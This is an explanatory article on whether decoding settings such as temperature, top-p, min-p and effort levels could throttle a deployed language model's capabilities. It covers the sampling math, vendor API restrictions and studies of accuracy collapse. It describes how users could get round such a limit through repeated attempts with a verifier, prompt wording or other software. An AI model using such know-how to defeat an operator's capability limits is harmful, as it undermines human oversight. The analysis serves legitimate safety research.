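# Can decoding settings limit what a deployed AI model can do?

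## What decoding settings are and what a throttle must do

Decoding settings control how a trained language model generates text. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is. Others exclude unlikely words, cap the amount of reasoning before an answer, or set effort to a named level such as "low" or "high". None of them changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned.

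Developers usually use these settings to trade variety against consistency, or quality against cost. In principle, the settings could also serve as a safety measure. A company that found its model too capable in some dangerous field might turn a setting down to weaken the model's output until it had a better solution. A capability throttle is a setting that an operator changes to lower, by a known amount, what users can get from an unchanged model. Whether any existing setting could work as a throttle depends first on how it affects the way the model generates text.

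### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In this formula, z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every probability is above zero, and they add up to one. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or the program reaches a length limit.

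Each token is drawn outside the network, so a setting that acts on the draw removes nothing from the model, and the scores at each step still reflect everything in the weights. But each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlucky draw can change all the text that follows. A throttle that acts on the draw therefore leaves the model's ability intact but can still disrupt how the model uses it.

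### Settings that act on the draw

The simplest way to choose a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one. Temperature covers the range between that and something close to pure chance. It is a number, T, by which the program divides every score before applying the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The ratio of the probabilities of tokens i and j is then exp((z_i − z_j) / T). Lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens and raising it narrows the gap, but the ranking never changes. The probabilities for a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0 are as follows.

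| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software decodes greedily instead. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for sending requests to Claude models from a program, warns that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". The page gives a permitted range of 0.0 to 1.0, with a default of 1.0, so on Claude models that accept the setting, a developer can sharpen the distribution but cannot flatten it beyond its original shape.

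Top-k, top-p and min-p are rules that discard unlikely tokens before the next token is sampled. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, so a top-k of 1 is greedy decoding. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and discards C. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. If min-p is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.7, tokens below 0.07 are discarded.

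The same settings can give different results in two programs, because some apply these rules before temperature and others after. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, which documents an older generation of its Gemini models, gives the order as top-k, then top-p, then temperature. Other software divides by the temperature first. With the three toy tokens, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, the order determines whether C can be drawn. If the program filters first, A and B already hold 96 percent of the probability, so C drops out and the temperature only evens out the odds between A and B. If the temperature comes first, A and B hold just 88 percent, so C stays in with a 12 percent chance.

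### Settings that act on the amount of work

Reasoning models generate text for their own use before they answer, and the tokens in that text are called thinking tokens. The same loop generates both the thinking tokens and the answer. Users of a hosted model often pay for thinking tokens without seeing them.

A thinking budget is a fixed limit on thinking tokens, enforced from outside the model. Anthropic used to offer one, and its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* shows how to replace it with an effort setting. In the guide's example, the old request allows 8,000 thinking tokens within a total of 16,000 output tokens. The new request keeps the total but sets effort to "medium" instead of setting a budget.

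The total in that example is a cruder limit, a cap on everything the model writes, including both thinking and answer. Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Opus models contrasts this cap with what it calls a task budget. The model isn't told about the cap, so the text just stops when it reaches the limit, possibly before any answer has appeared. A task budget puts a running countdown into the model's input so that the model can pace itself over a long job, but it is advisory, and the model can overrun it.

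An effort level is a named setting that a developer trains its model to treat as a signal of how much work to do. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and defines effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The signal covers thinking, visible text and calls to outside tools. According to Anthropic, the main effort setting shapes the prompt that the model receives, so unlike temperature it acts through the input, and the model responds as it was trained to. Google has a similar control called the thinking level, and its *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees".

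So a thinking budget is a numerical limit enforced by the software running the model, whereas an effort level is a request that the model has learned to follow. How well models follow it has to be measured.

### Why an operator might want a throttle

Decoding settings are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Retraining a model to remove an ability takes time and produces a new model whose other behaviour somebody has to test again. An operator can change a decoding setting on the server without retraining, and the change can apply to the next request. The operator can reverse it just as quickly if the alarm was false or the side effects are bad.

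Settings also apply to individual requests, so they can differ by user. A company could use one value for anonymous accounts and another for a vetted hospital or security firm, all with a single copy of the weights. Few other controls over a model's ability are this easy to vary between customers.

None of this helps unless the setting really does limit what people can get. A useful throttle would have to pass five tests.

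1. The effect is monotone: moving the setting further in one direction never raises ability again.
2. An operator can predict the size of the effect across tasks and models.
3. The effect survives a user who adapts to it.
4. The setting does not raise harmful output.
5. The user cannot change it.

### What counts as ability

The tests need a definition of ability, and the obvious candidate is too narrow. Most benchmarks report single-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks that a model solves when it tries once. A person who badly wants a result does not stop at one try. They may rewrite the prompt, split the task into parts, or run the model fifty times and keep the best attempt. The quantity that matters for a throttle is what the most effective of these approaches achieves:

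C(s) = max over π in Π(s, B) of E[score of π]

C(s) is the model's ability at setting s. B is the user's budget in money, time or tokens, and Π(s, B) is the set of strategies that the budget allows while the operator holds the setting at s. E is the expected value, used because the model's output is random. If larger s is meant to be stricter, the effect is monotone when C(s′) ≤ C(s) for every s′ > s.

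Single-attempt accuracy can never exceed C(s), because making a single attempt is one of the available strategies. But it can fall a long way while C(s) barely changes. Suppose a setting cuts single-attempt accuracy on some task from 50 percent to 10 percent, and a user can make twenty independent attempts and has a verifier (any means of telling a correct attempt from a wrong one, such as a test suite). That user's success rate falls only from almost 100 percent to 88 percent.

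The definition also implies monotonicity when an operator sets a ceiling and lets users pick any lower value. Suppose the ceiling is 16,000 output tokens. Every strategy available under it is also available under a ceiling of 64,000, so tightening the ceiling can only remove options, and C(s) cannot rise. This holds even for a model that does worse when it thinks too long, because a user with the looser ceiling can set a lower limit. Monotonicity is not guaranteed when the operator fixes an exact value. If everyone must use a temperature of 1.5, nobody can use 0.7, and it takes experiments to find out which of the two leaves users with more ability.

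However, researchers can only measure the strategies they have thought of, and the best of those gives a lower bound on C(s). Finding one workaround is enough to show that a throttle fails, but no number of failed attempts proves that it works. Many failed attempts by people with strong incentives to succeed would still be some evidence that it does.

### What each test asks for

Monotonicity concerns only the direction in which C(s) changes. A monotonic setting could still be useless if C(s) is almost flat, or if it is flat for most of the range and then collapses.

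A throttle must be predictable, meaning that the operator knows how much a setting will reduce capability before relying on it, both on the dangerous task and on next month's model. This is hard because errors compound over many tokens. Suppose a setting lowers the chance of an acceptable token from 99.99 to 99.9 percent at every step. The chance of getting through a ten-token answer without a bad token falls from 99.9 to 99.0 percent, while for a 2,000-token answer it falls from 82 to 14 percent. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figures would be different, but the dependence on length is a reason to doubt that a drop measured on short questions will carry over to long projects. Effort levels are also hard to predict because the same label can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*,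 that model tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 did at the same level.

A throttle survives adaptation to the extent that the drop in single-attempt accuracy also appears in C(s). In the example with twenty attempts, less than a third of the drop did. This share depends heavily on the budget and on whether the user has a verifier. Someone writing an exploit can run it to see whether it works, but someone designing a pathogen has no such quick check. The same setting on the same model might therefore be an effective throttle in one field but not in another.

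The test on harmful output is needed because the risk of harm depends on whether a model refuses as well as on what it is able to do. A model generates refusals token by token, in the same loop as its other text, so a setting that disrupts sampling or shortens the reasoning can disrupt refusals too. A throttle that made a model somewhat worse at chemistry but raised its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that it carries out, could leave the public worse off.

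Finally, who controls the setting is a separate question from how users adapt to it. A user who raises the effort level from low to high has changed the setting, while a user who can't do that and writes "think carefully" in the prompt instead is adapting. Anthropic recommends roughly that kind of line to developers who must keep Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort but want deeper reasoning from it. "User" can also refer to two different groups. A person typing into a chat app gets the settings the app's developer chose, while anyone with an account for the programming interface is the developer. For misuse, the second group is the one to plan for, because a determined person can open an account.

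### Who controls the settings today

Anyone can download an open-weights model and run the sampling loop on their own machine. Ollama, a program for running such models locally, takes its sampling settings from the code that calls it, as TanStack's guide for programmers, *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, shows. Users can also write their own sampling loop, so no decoding setting can work as a throttle on these models, whatever its effect on accuracy.

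Closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, used to be fairly permissive as well. The newest ones are much less so.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot use the two settings with those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so developers can use the settings there by switching reasoning off. The same instruction covers log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. An outside developer could use them to partly reconstruct the distribution and apply their own temperature.

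According to Anthropic's Opus migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that changes temperature, top_p or top_k from its default, or that asks for a fixed thinking budget. Anthropic advises developers to omit the sampling settings and steer the model through prompting. Its smaller and larger models have followed. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters and thinking budgets among the settings that produce an error, and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers moving to the current flagship to omit temperature, top_p and top_k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers that model on Amazon's cloud service, requires a temperature of 1.0 but still permits a top_p from 0.99 to just under 1.0. That excludes only the least likely tokens, which together hold at most one percent of the probability.

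Google says that, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its servers ignore temperature, top_p and top_k, and that future generations will return an error if a developer sends them. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the same of that model, and adds that settings which penalise repeated words already cause an error.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Amount of thinking |
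|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on the user's machine | User sets them freely | User sets it freely |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developer must leave them out | Developer picks an effort level; "none" unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Developer must leave them out unless effort is "none" | Developer picks an effort level, including "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Non-default values return an error | Developer picks an effort level; fixed budgets return an error |
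| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | No effect | Developer picks a thinking level |

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops custom sampling values for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A researcher who tested a range of temperatures through it would find no trend and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model, when the temperature had never changed.

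On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newest Claude and Gemini models, temperature already meets the requirement that the user cannot change it, because each company fixes its value. It does not meet the requirement on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, where a developer can switch reasoning off and then set the temperature. Effort levels do not meet the requirement either. Anyone who can send a request to Claude Fable 5.2 can choose any of its five levels, including max. To use effort as a throttle, an operator would first have to withdraw the upper levels from some accounts.

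## How temperature changes accuracy in one attempt

Single-attempt accuracy usually changes little as the temperature rises from zero to one. Somewhere above one, accuracy falls steeply, often to zero, and an increase of a few tenths can turn a working model into one that writes gibberish. This pattern follows from the softmax formula and the size of the vocabulary, and it makes temperature awkward to use for gradually limiting what a model can do.

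### Why accuracy stays flat and then collapses

Take a step at which exactly one token is right. At temperature 1 the model gives that token a probability of 0.95, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.05 equally, so each of them has a probability of one in a million. Dividing every score by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. The right token's probability is therefore

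p(T) = 0.95^(1/T) / (0.95^(1/T) + 50,000 × 0.000001^(1/T))

| Temperature | Right token | All 50,000 others together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 34% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

Lowering the temperature below 1 can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, because the right token already has a 95 percent probability at temperature 1. Raising it can reduce accuracy to nearly zero, and most of the drop occurs between 1.1 and 1.5.

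Accuracy collapses even though the right token is still the most likely one. At temperature 1, it is 950,000 times as likely as each of the 50,000 other tokens. At temperature 2, it is only about 975 times as likely, which is the square root of 950,000. Greedy decoding would still pick it every time, but sampling usually picks another token, because the others together are now about 51 times as likely as the right one.

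More generally, if the right token is r times as likely as each of N equal rivals at temperature 1, it holds exactly half of the probability when r^(1/T) = N, which gives

T = ln r / ln N

In the example, the model's chance of choosing the right token falls to 50 percent at a temperature of 1.27. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95 at temperature 1, its chance would fall to 50 percent at 1.64. Two models that both look reliable at temperature 1 can therefore behave very differently at 1.3, where the more confident one would still choose correctly 94 percent of the time and the less confident one 44 percent.

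In real distributions, several tokens would often do equally well, and some unlikely tokens are much more plausible than others, so the drop is more gradual than in the example. But real distributions do have a long tail of unlikely tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined one step in a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and counted how many tokens it took to cover 90 percent of the probability. With the same story up to that point, it took 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2.

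### How token errors compound

The compounding of errors over a long answer has a simple formula. If each token has an independent chance e of being an error that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no such error is

(1 − e)^n

For small e this is close to exp(−en), so half of all answers fail at a length of about 0.69/e tokens. That is 6,900 tokens when the error rate is 0.01 percent and 69 tokens when it is 1 percent.

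Small changes in temperature can change e by a large factor. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99.99 percent at temperature 1, and 50,000 other tokens share the rest equally. The table applies the two formulas to a short answer and a long one.

| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | 200-token answer has none | 2,000-token answer has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 98% | 82% |
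| 1.1 | 0.06% | 88% | 29% |
| 1.2 | 0.28% | 57% | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 1.0% | 13% | almost 0% |

An operator who tested a temperature of 1.1 on short answers would see accuracy fall by ten points and might consider that mild. On answers ten times as long, accuracy would fall by 53 points at the same temperature, and an operator rarely knows in advance how long a user's task will be.

If a model repairs a share c of its mistakes, its chance of success rises to (1 − (1 − c)e)^n. With c at 90 percent, the 200-token answer at temperature 1.3 succeeds 82 percent of the time instead of 13 percent, and the 2,000-token answer succeeds 13 percent of the time instead of almost never. In this example, repairing 90 percent of mistakes has the same effect as lowering the temperature by only about 0.17, because the error rate rises so quickly with temperature.

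A higher temperature causes more errors and also makes them harder to correct. The program draws the correcting tokens at the same high temperature as all the others, and the model has to work from text that already contains errors. Roush and colleagues describe long-output failure as a buildup of small sampling errors, each of which moves the text a little further from anything the model handles well, until it can't recover.

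### Measurements from zero to one

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) is the usual reference on this question. It tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions from ten existing problem sets in fields such as law, medicine, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-3.5 also took a larger exam of 1,000 questions, again with no significant change overall.

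GPT-3.5 was the only model that Renze and Guven tested at temperatures above 1. Its accuracy stayed flat up to 1, began to fall soon after as the text became incoherent, and reached zero at about 1.6. This pattern comes from a single model that is now several generations old.

Accuracy on individual problems changed a lot with temperature, even though the average stayed flat. On two of the ten problem sets, one of analytical reasoning for law-school admission and one of school mathematics, the statistical test did find a difference between temperatures. Renze and Guven traced it to temperature zero, where a model tends to get a given problem right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. With some randomness, a problem that had scored 100 percent might score 70, and one that had scored zero might score 30. These shifts roughly cancelled out in the average, but they matter a good deal for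 a throttle, because a problem that the model never solves at one temperature may be solvable at another, and a user with several attempts can take advantage of that.

Small errors also matter less on multiple-choice questions, since a model can write a clumsy sentence and still choose the right letter. Newer studies use tasks where small errors count. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to write code that simulates mechanical systems such as pendulums and slider-cranks. They ran the models at temperatures from 0 to 1 on 50 kinds of task, with 20 random variations of each. An answer counted as correct only if both the structure of the mechanical model and its numerical results matched an expert's version.

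The effect of raising the temperature from 0 to 1 differed sharply by model. Ministral-3, the weakest of the six, fell from 54 percent accuracy to 42 percent. With around a thousand tasks per run, a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance. Two Gemma 4 models from Google barely changed. The other models declined when they answered without extended reasoning, but gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did better at higher temperatures when its reasoning was set to medium.

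The downward slope makes sense because lowering the temperature can only recover the accuracy a model loses to unlucky draws at temperature 1. A model that is unsure of many tokens in a precise piece of code can lose more this way. The improvement in gpt-oss is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model can use some variety in its approach and then check the result before answering.

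The effect of temperature also varied in direction on ORACLE, a benchmark in which a model sends inputs to a hidden function, observes the outputs and tries to work out the rule. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature 0 with temperature 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and with 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The three models were tested on six kinds of task, each with an easy and a hard set, which gave 36 comparisons. The difference went one way in 16, the other way in 13, and was zero in 7. DeepSeek-V3 had the two largest differences, 27.1 points on easy circuit puzzles and 13.5 points in the opposite direction on hard strategy games.

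Yin and colleagues call the influence of temperature slight, which is a fair description of the average effect but an odd one for a 27-point gap. The sets are small and the benchmark includes no statistical analysis, so much of the variation may be noise. An operator could not use these figures to predict how temperature would affect accuracy on a particular task.

Some apparent effects are too small to interpret. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on mathematics was 31.4 percent at temperature 0, 32.1 percent at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5 percent at 1.0. The paper treats moderate temperatures as the best, but each setting had only 156 answers, so the best and worst settings differ by four correct answers.

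Other studies found no consistent effect. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles that involve combining letters and shapes in the imagination, such as recognising an umbrella in a rotated D joined to a J. It found no significant difference between temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0. *Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) tested older, smaller models on finding mistakes in machine-learning code, and found that no temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 was consistently best.

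Setting the temperature to 0, known as greedy decoding, sometimes traps a model in a loop. Once the model has repeated a passage, the most likely continuation is to repeat it again, and there is no randomness to break the cycle. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how well models use outside tools, the reasoning model QwQ-32B fell into repetition on 34 of 1,000 tasks at temperature 0 and on 22 at a higher temperature. Its overall score hardly changed, from 75.47 to 75.60 percent.

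The effect is larger in a model damaged by compression. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models whose weights were compressed to two bits each to save memory. At two bits, Qwen3-32B scored 60.6 percent with greedy decoding and 65.0 percent at a temperature of 0.6. The share of answers with loops fell from 28.8 to 18.0 percent, and the average answer length fell by more than a quarter. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 16 to 17 percent at both settings because compression had already broken it.

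When models act as agents, using tools over many steps to complete a task, the best temperature again depends on the model. On the optimisation problems in *OPT-BENCH* (2025), closed models generally did worse at 0.8 than at lower temperatures, while the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B held steady or improved slightly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models on agent tasks at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best at around 0.85 to 1.0 and the other at 0.55. The second was less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its top-p and top-k settings excluded many unlikely tokens.

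An operator could do little to limit a model's single-attempt accuracy by changing the temperature between zero and one. The largest reliable loss in these studies was 12 points, for Ministral-3, the weakest model in its group. Several stronger models lost nothing or gained. Accuracy also does not consistently rise or fall with temperature in this range, since it is often highest somewhere in the middle.

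### Measurements above one

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of where accuracy starts to collapse. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains harder multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Prompts, questions and grading stayed the same throughout, and the models answered with their thinking modes off.

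As temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro. The other seven lost at most 10, and each of their results is compatible with a loss of 4 points or less. On GSM8K, where answers are about half as long, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 38, while no other model lost more than 12.

La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so the individual figures are uncertain by around ten points in either direction. The MMLU-Pro questions all came from the business category, although Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more accuracy than two other models on a second set drawn from every category. The division between fragile and robust models still looks reliable. Llama-3.2-3B lost about the same amount of accuracy when La Rosa ran it at full precision in different software.

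Almost all of the lost accuracy came from responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer. In the six fragile models, the share of these responses rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label a sample of the raw text without being told the temperature. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B responses that hit the limit, all those at 1.3 were nonsense, while all those at 0.7 were sensible text that had been cut off.

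For three of the six fragile models, accuracy on the responses that reached an answer at temperature 1.3 was within a percentage point of greedy decoding on the same questions. High temperature turned some of these models' responses into nonsense and left the rest about as good as before, rather than making the models reason like weaker ones. This is a weakness in a way of limiting capability, because anyone can recognise nonsense and ask again.

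The size of the drop was also hard to predict from related models. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. The Qwen3 models that La Rosa tested were robust, but Qwen3.5-9B, from the next generation, was fragile. A company that calibrated a temperature for one release would therefore have to recalibrate it for the next, even if only the final stages of training had changed.

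Robust models also collapse, but at higher temperatures. La Rosa tested three models at temperatures up to 2.0 and counted a model as collapsed once its accuracy fell below half of its level at 0.7. All three collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B did so at the lowest temperature, followed by Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-3-12B. Each model collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, as we would expect if errors compound, since the MMLU-Pro answers are longer.

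A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands on one problem, and a single malformed command can end the attempt. Roush and colleagues tested such agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from software projects, in which a solution counts only if it passes the project's own tests. In their longest runs, which covered 50 problems and allowed up to 500 steps, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B solved 46 percent of the problems at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. At temperature 2, agents built on that model and on two larger Qwen3.5 models solved none, and the 9B agent's commands became garbled within a few turns.

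These figures are for temperature alone. Some rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling can delay or prevent the collapse, which makes it even harder for an operator to get a predictable effect.

Thinking before answering does not seem to prevent a loss of accuracy above temperature 1. Roush and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B programming problems in its thinking mode, with room for 32,000 tokens. It solved between 61 and 64 percent at temperatures up to 1, but 51 percent at 1.3 with a top-p of 0.95. Accuracy also fell 10 points in La Rosa's only test of a thinking mode, which used Qwen3-8B and just 25 questions. Together with the improvement in gpt-oss below temperature 1, these results suggest that reasoning gives a model the chance to catch its errors but also adds thousands of tokens in which new ones can occur.

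Accuracy can collapse at a lower temperature when the model has more to read, even if the answer is short. Roush and colleagues hid pairs of keys and values in novels and asked models to find particular values. In texts of a million tokens, models retrieved about three quarters of the values at temperature 1 but 48 percent at 1.5 with plain sampling. The loss was smaller in shorter texts. They attribute this to models being less certain of the answer in a long text, so that unlikely tokens start with a larger share of the probability. In the earlier formula, r is smaller and the halfway temperature is lower.

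Both studies tested only open-weight models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on most of the newest closed models because the developers fix the temperature, though the developers could. A stronger model has more confident distributions, so its accuracy might collapse at a higher temperature. It would still collapse, because at a high enough temperature the many wrong tokens in a vocabulary of this size are together far more likely than the right one.

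Temperature is useful for partly limiting a model only in the range where accuracy is falling, between no effect and nonsense. That range depends on the model, the length of the task and the amount of text the model has read. At a temperature of 1.3, one model might lose no accuracy on a short question, while another loses most of its accuracy on a slightly longer one. An operator who wanted to halve a dangerous ability therefore couldn't rely on a single temperature.

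### Why randomness works as a limit in chess

Chess programs show that deliberate randomness can lower ability by a known amount under the right conditions. Stockfish, a free program much stronger than any human player, has a skill level from 0 to 20 and an alternative setting that takes a target Elo rating. Elo is the standard scale of playing strength, and it converts a difference in rating into an expected result. A player rated d points below an opponent should score, on average,

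1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. That is 24 percent for a gap of 200 points and 9 percent for a gap of 400. In recent versions of Stockfish the target can be anywhere from 1320 to 3190.

When Stockfish's strength setting is below full, it still searches the position and scores the moves, but it keeps at least four candidate moves instead of only the best one. It then adds a bonus to each candidate's score. Part of the bonus makes up some of the gap between that move and the best move, and part is random. Stockfish plays the move with the highest total. At lower levels, the bonuses are larger and Stockfish chooses after a shallower search, so weak moves become more common.

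Stockfish converts a target rating into a skill level using a curve fitted to the results of test games. According to its documentation, the developers calibrated the scale in games with 120 seconds per player plus one second per move, and anchored it to a public rating list for chess engines. The same setting can correspond to a somewhat different rating with much more or less time on the clock, or against humans.

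The calibration carries over from the test games to the next game because every chess game has the same rules and starting position, and games vary far less in length and difficulty than the tasks people bring to a language model. An operator who calibrated a temperature on school mathematics would not learn much about how it would affect a coding agent that issues hundreds of commands.

Chess also has one agreed measure of success, which is whether a game is won, drawn or lost, and a computer can play thousands of games overnight. Because the rating comes from whole games, it reflects the combined effect of weak moves. Language models have many benchmarks but no single scale on which a 200-point drop means the same thing in chemistry, programming and law.

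The most important difference is that Stockfish makes only one random choice per turn, among complete, legal moves it has already evaluated. A bad choice may lose a piece, but it can't produce an illegal move, and on the next turn the program analyses the new position as accurately as before. Temperature affects the choice of each token, thousands of times in an answer, and the candidates include every nonsensical token in the vocabulary. Stockfish's opponent also can't ask for twenty moves and keep the best, as a model's user might do with answers.

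The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to write several complete answers, score each one and return one of the weaker ones. That would avoid the gibberish, but the operator would need a reliable way to score answers in every field the limit was meant to cover.

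## Top-p, top-k, min-p and repetition penalties

A high temperature ruins text by moving probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. Top-p, top-k and min-p remove unlikely tokens before sampling, so they can prevent much of that damage. Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens already in the text, and they can harm code and mathematics even at ordinary temperatures.

### How each rule chooses what to keep

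Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the most likely tokens and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, top-p keeps just enough to reach a set total probability, and min-p keeps those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so they add up to one again.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*. In one example, a sentence about rainbows breaks off just before the word "light". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at temperature 1 and 34.4 percent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p raised the probability to only 38.2 percent, because it had to keep many poor candidates to reach its probability threshold. Min-p kept only "light", at 80.9 percent, and "sunlight", at 19.1 percent.

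Min-p removes most of the randomness at steps where the model is confident, which is also where sampling a wrong word would most damage a technical answer. It has less effect where many words could come next. In a sentence about a sword fight, for example, the most likely word had a probability of 11.9 percent at temperature 3, and min-p raised that only to 18.5 percent.

### Why the order matters

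In the earlier example, the right token has a probability of 95 percent and 50,000 others share the remaining 5 percent equally. If the operator sets a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95, the result depends on which setting the program applies first. If it applies top-p first, the right token reaches 95 percent by itself, so the program discards all the others and chooses the right token at any temperature. If it applies the temperature first, the right token falls to 16 percent, and top-p has to keep about 47,000 of the others to reach 95 percent. Rescaling then raises the right token's probability to only 17 percent.

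The table gives the right token's final probability under each rule.

| Rule | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Top-p of 0.95, before temperature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-p of 0.95, after temperature | 17% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Top-k of 40, either order | 99.6% | 96% | 20% |
| Min-p of 0.1, before temperature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-p of 0.1, after temperature | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

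The order makes no difference to top-k because temperature never changes the ranking. Min-p, applied after temperature, cancels the heat completely up to a point. If the top token is r times as likely as a rival at temperature 1, a min-p of m removes that rival as long as

T < ln r / ln(1/m)

Here r is 950,000 and m is 0.1, so the temperature limit is 5.98. Just above it, all 50,000 rivals become available for sampling again at once. Rivals in real text differ in probability, so they would return gradually, but an operator could still raise the temperature a long way before accuracy fell much.

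La Rosa measured how much these choices matter for a model that performs poorly at high temperatures. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 1.3. It includes top-nσ, a rule that keeps tokens whose scores are within n standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature scales the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

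| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Top-p of 0.95, after temperature | 16.0% |
| Top-k of 40 | 26.8% |
| Top-p of 0.95, before temperature | 37.5% |
| Min-p of 0.05, after temperature | 39.5% |
| Min-p of 0.05, before temperature | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ, with n = 1 | 48.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 54.0% |

With the same temperature and top-p, accuracy is either 16.0 or 37.5 percent, depending on whether tokens are discarded before or after temperature is applied. The popular program llama.cpp discards tokens first by default, while Nguyen and colleagues say that two other common packages, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, apply min-p after temperature. An operator who calibrated settings to limit a model in one program could therefore get very different performance by using them in another.

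### Tightening and loosening the rules

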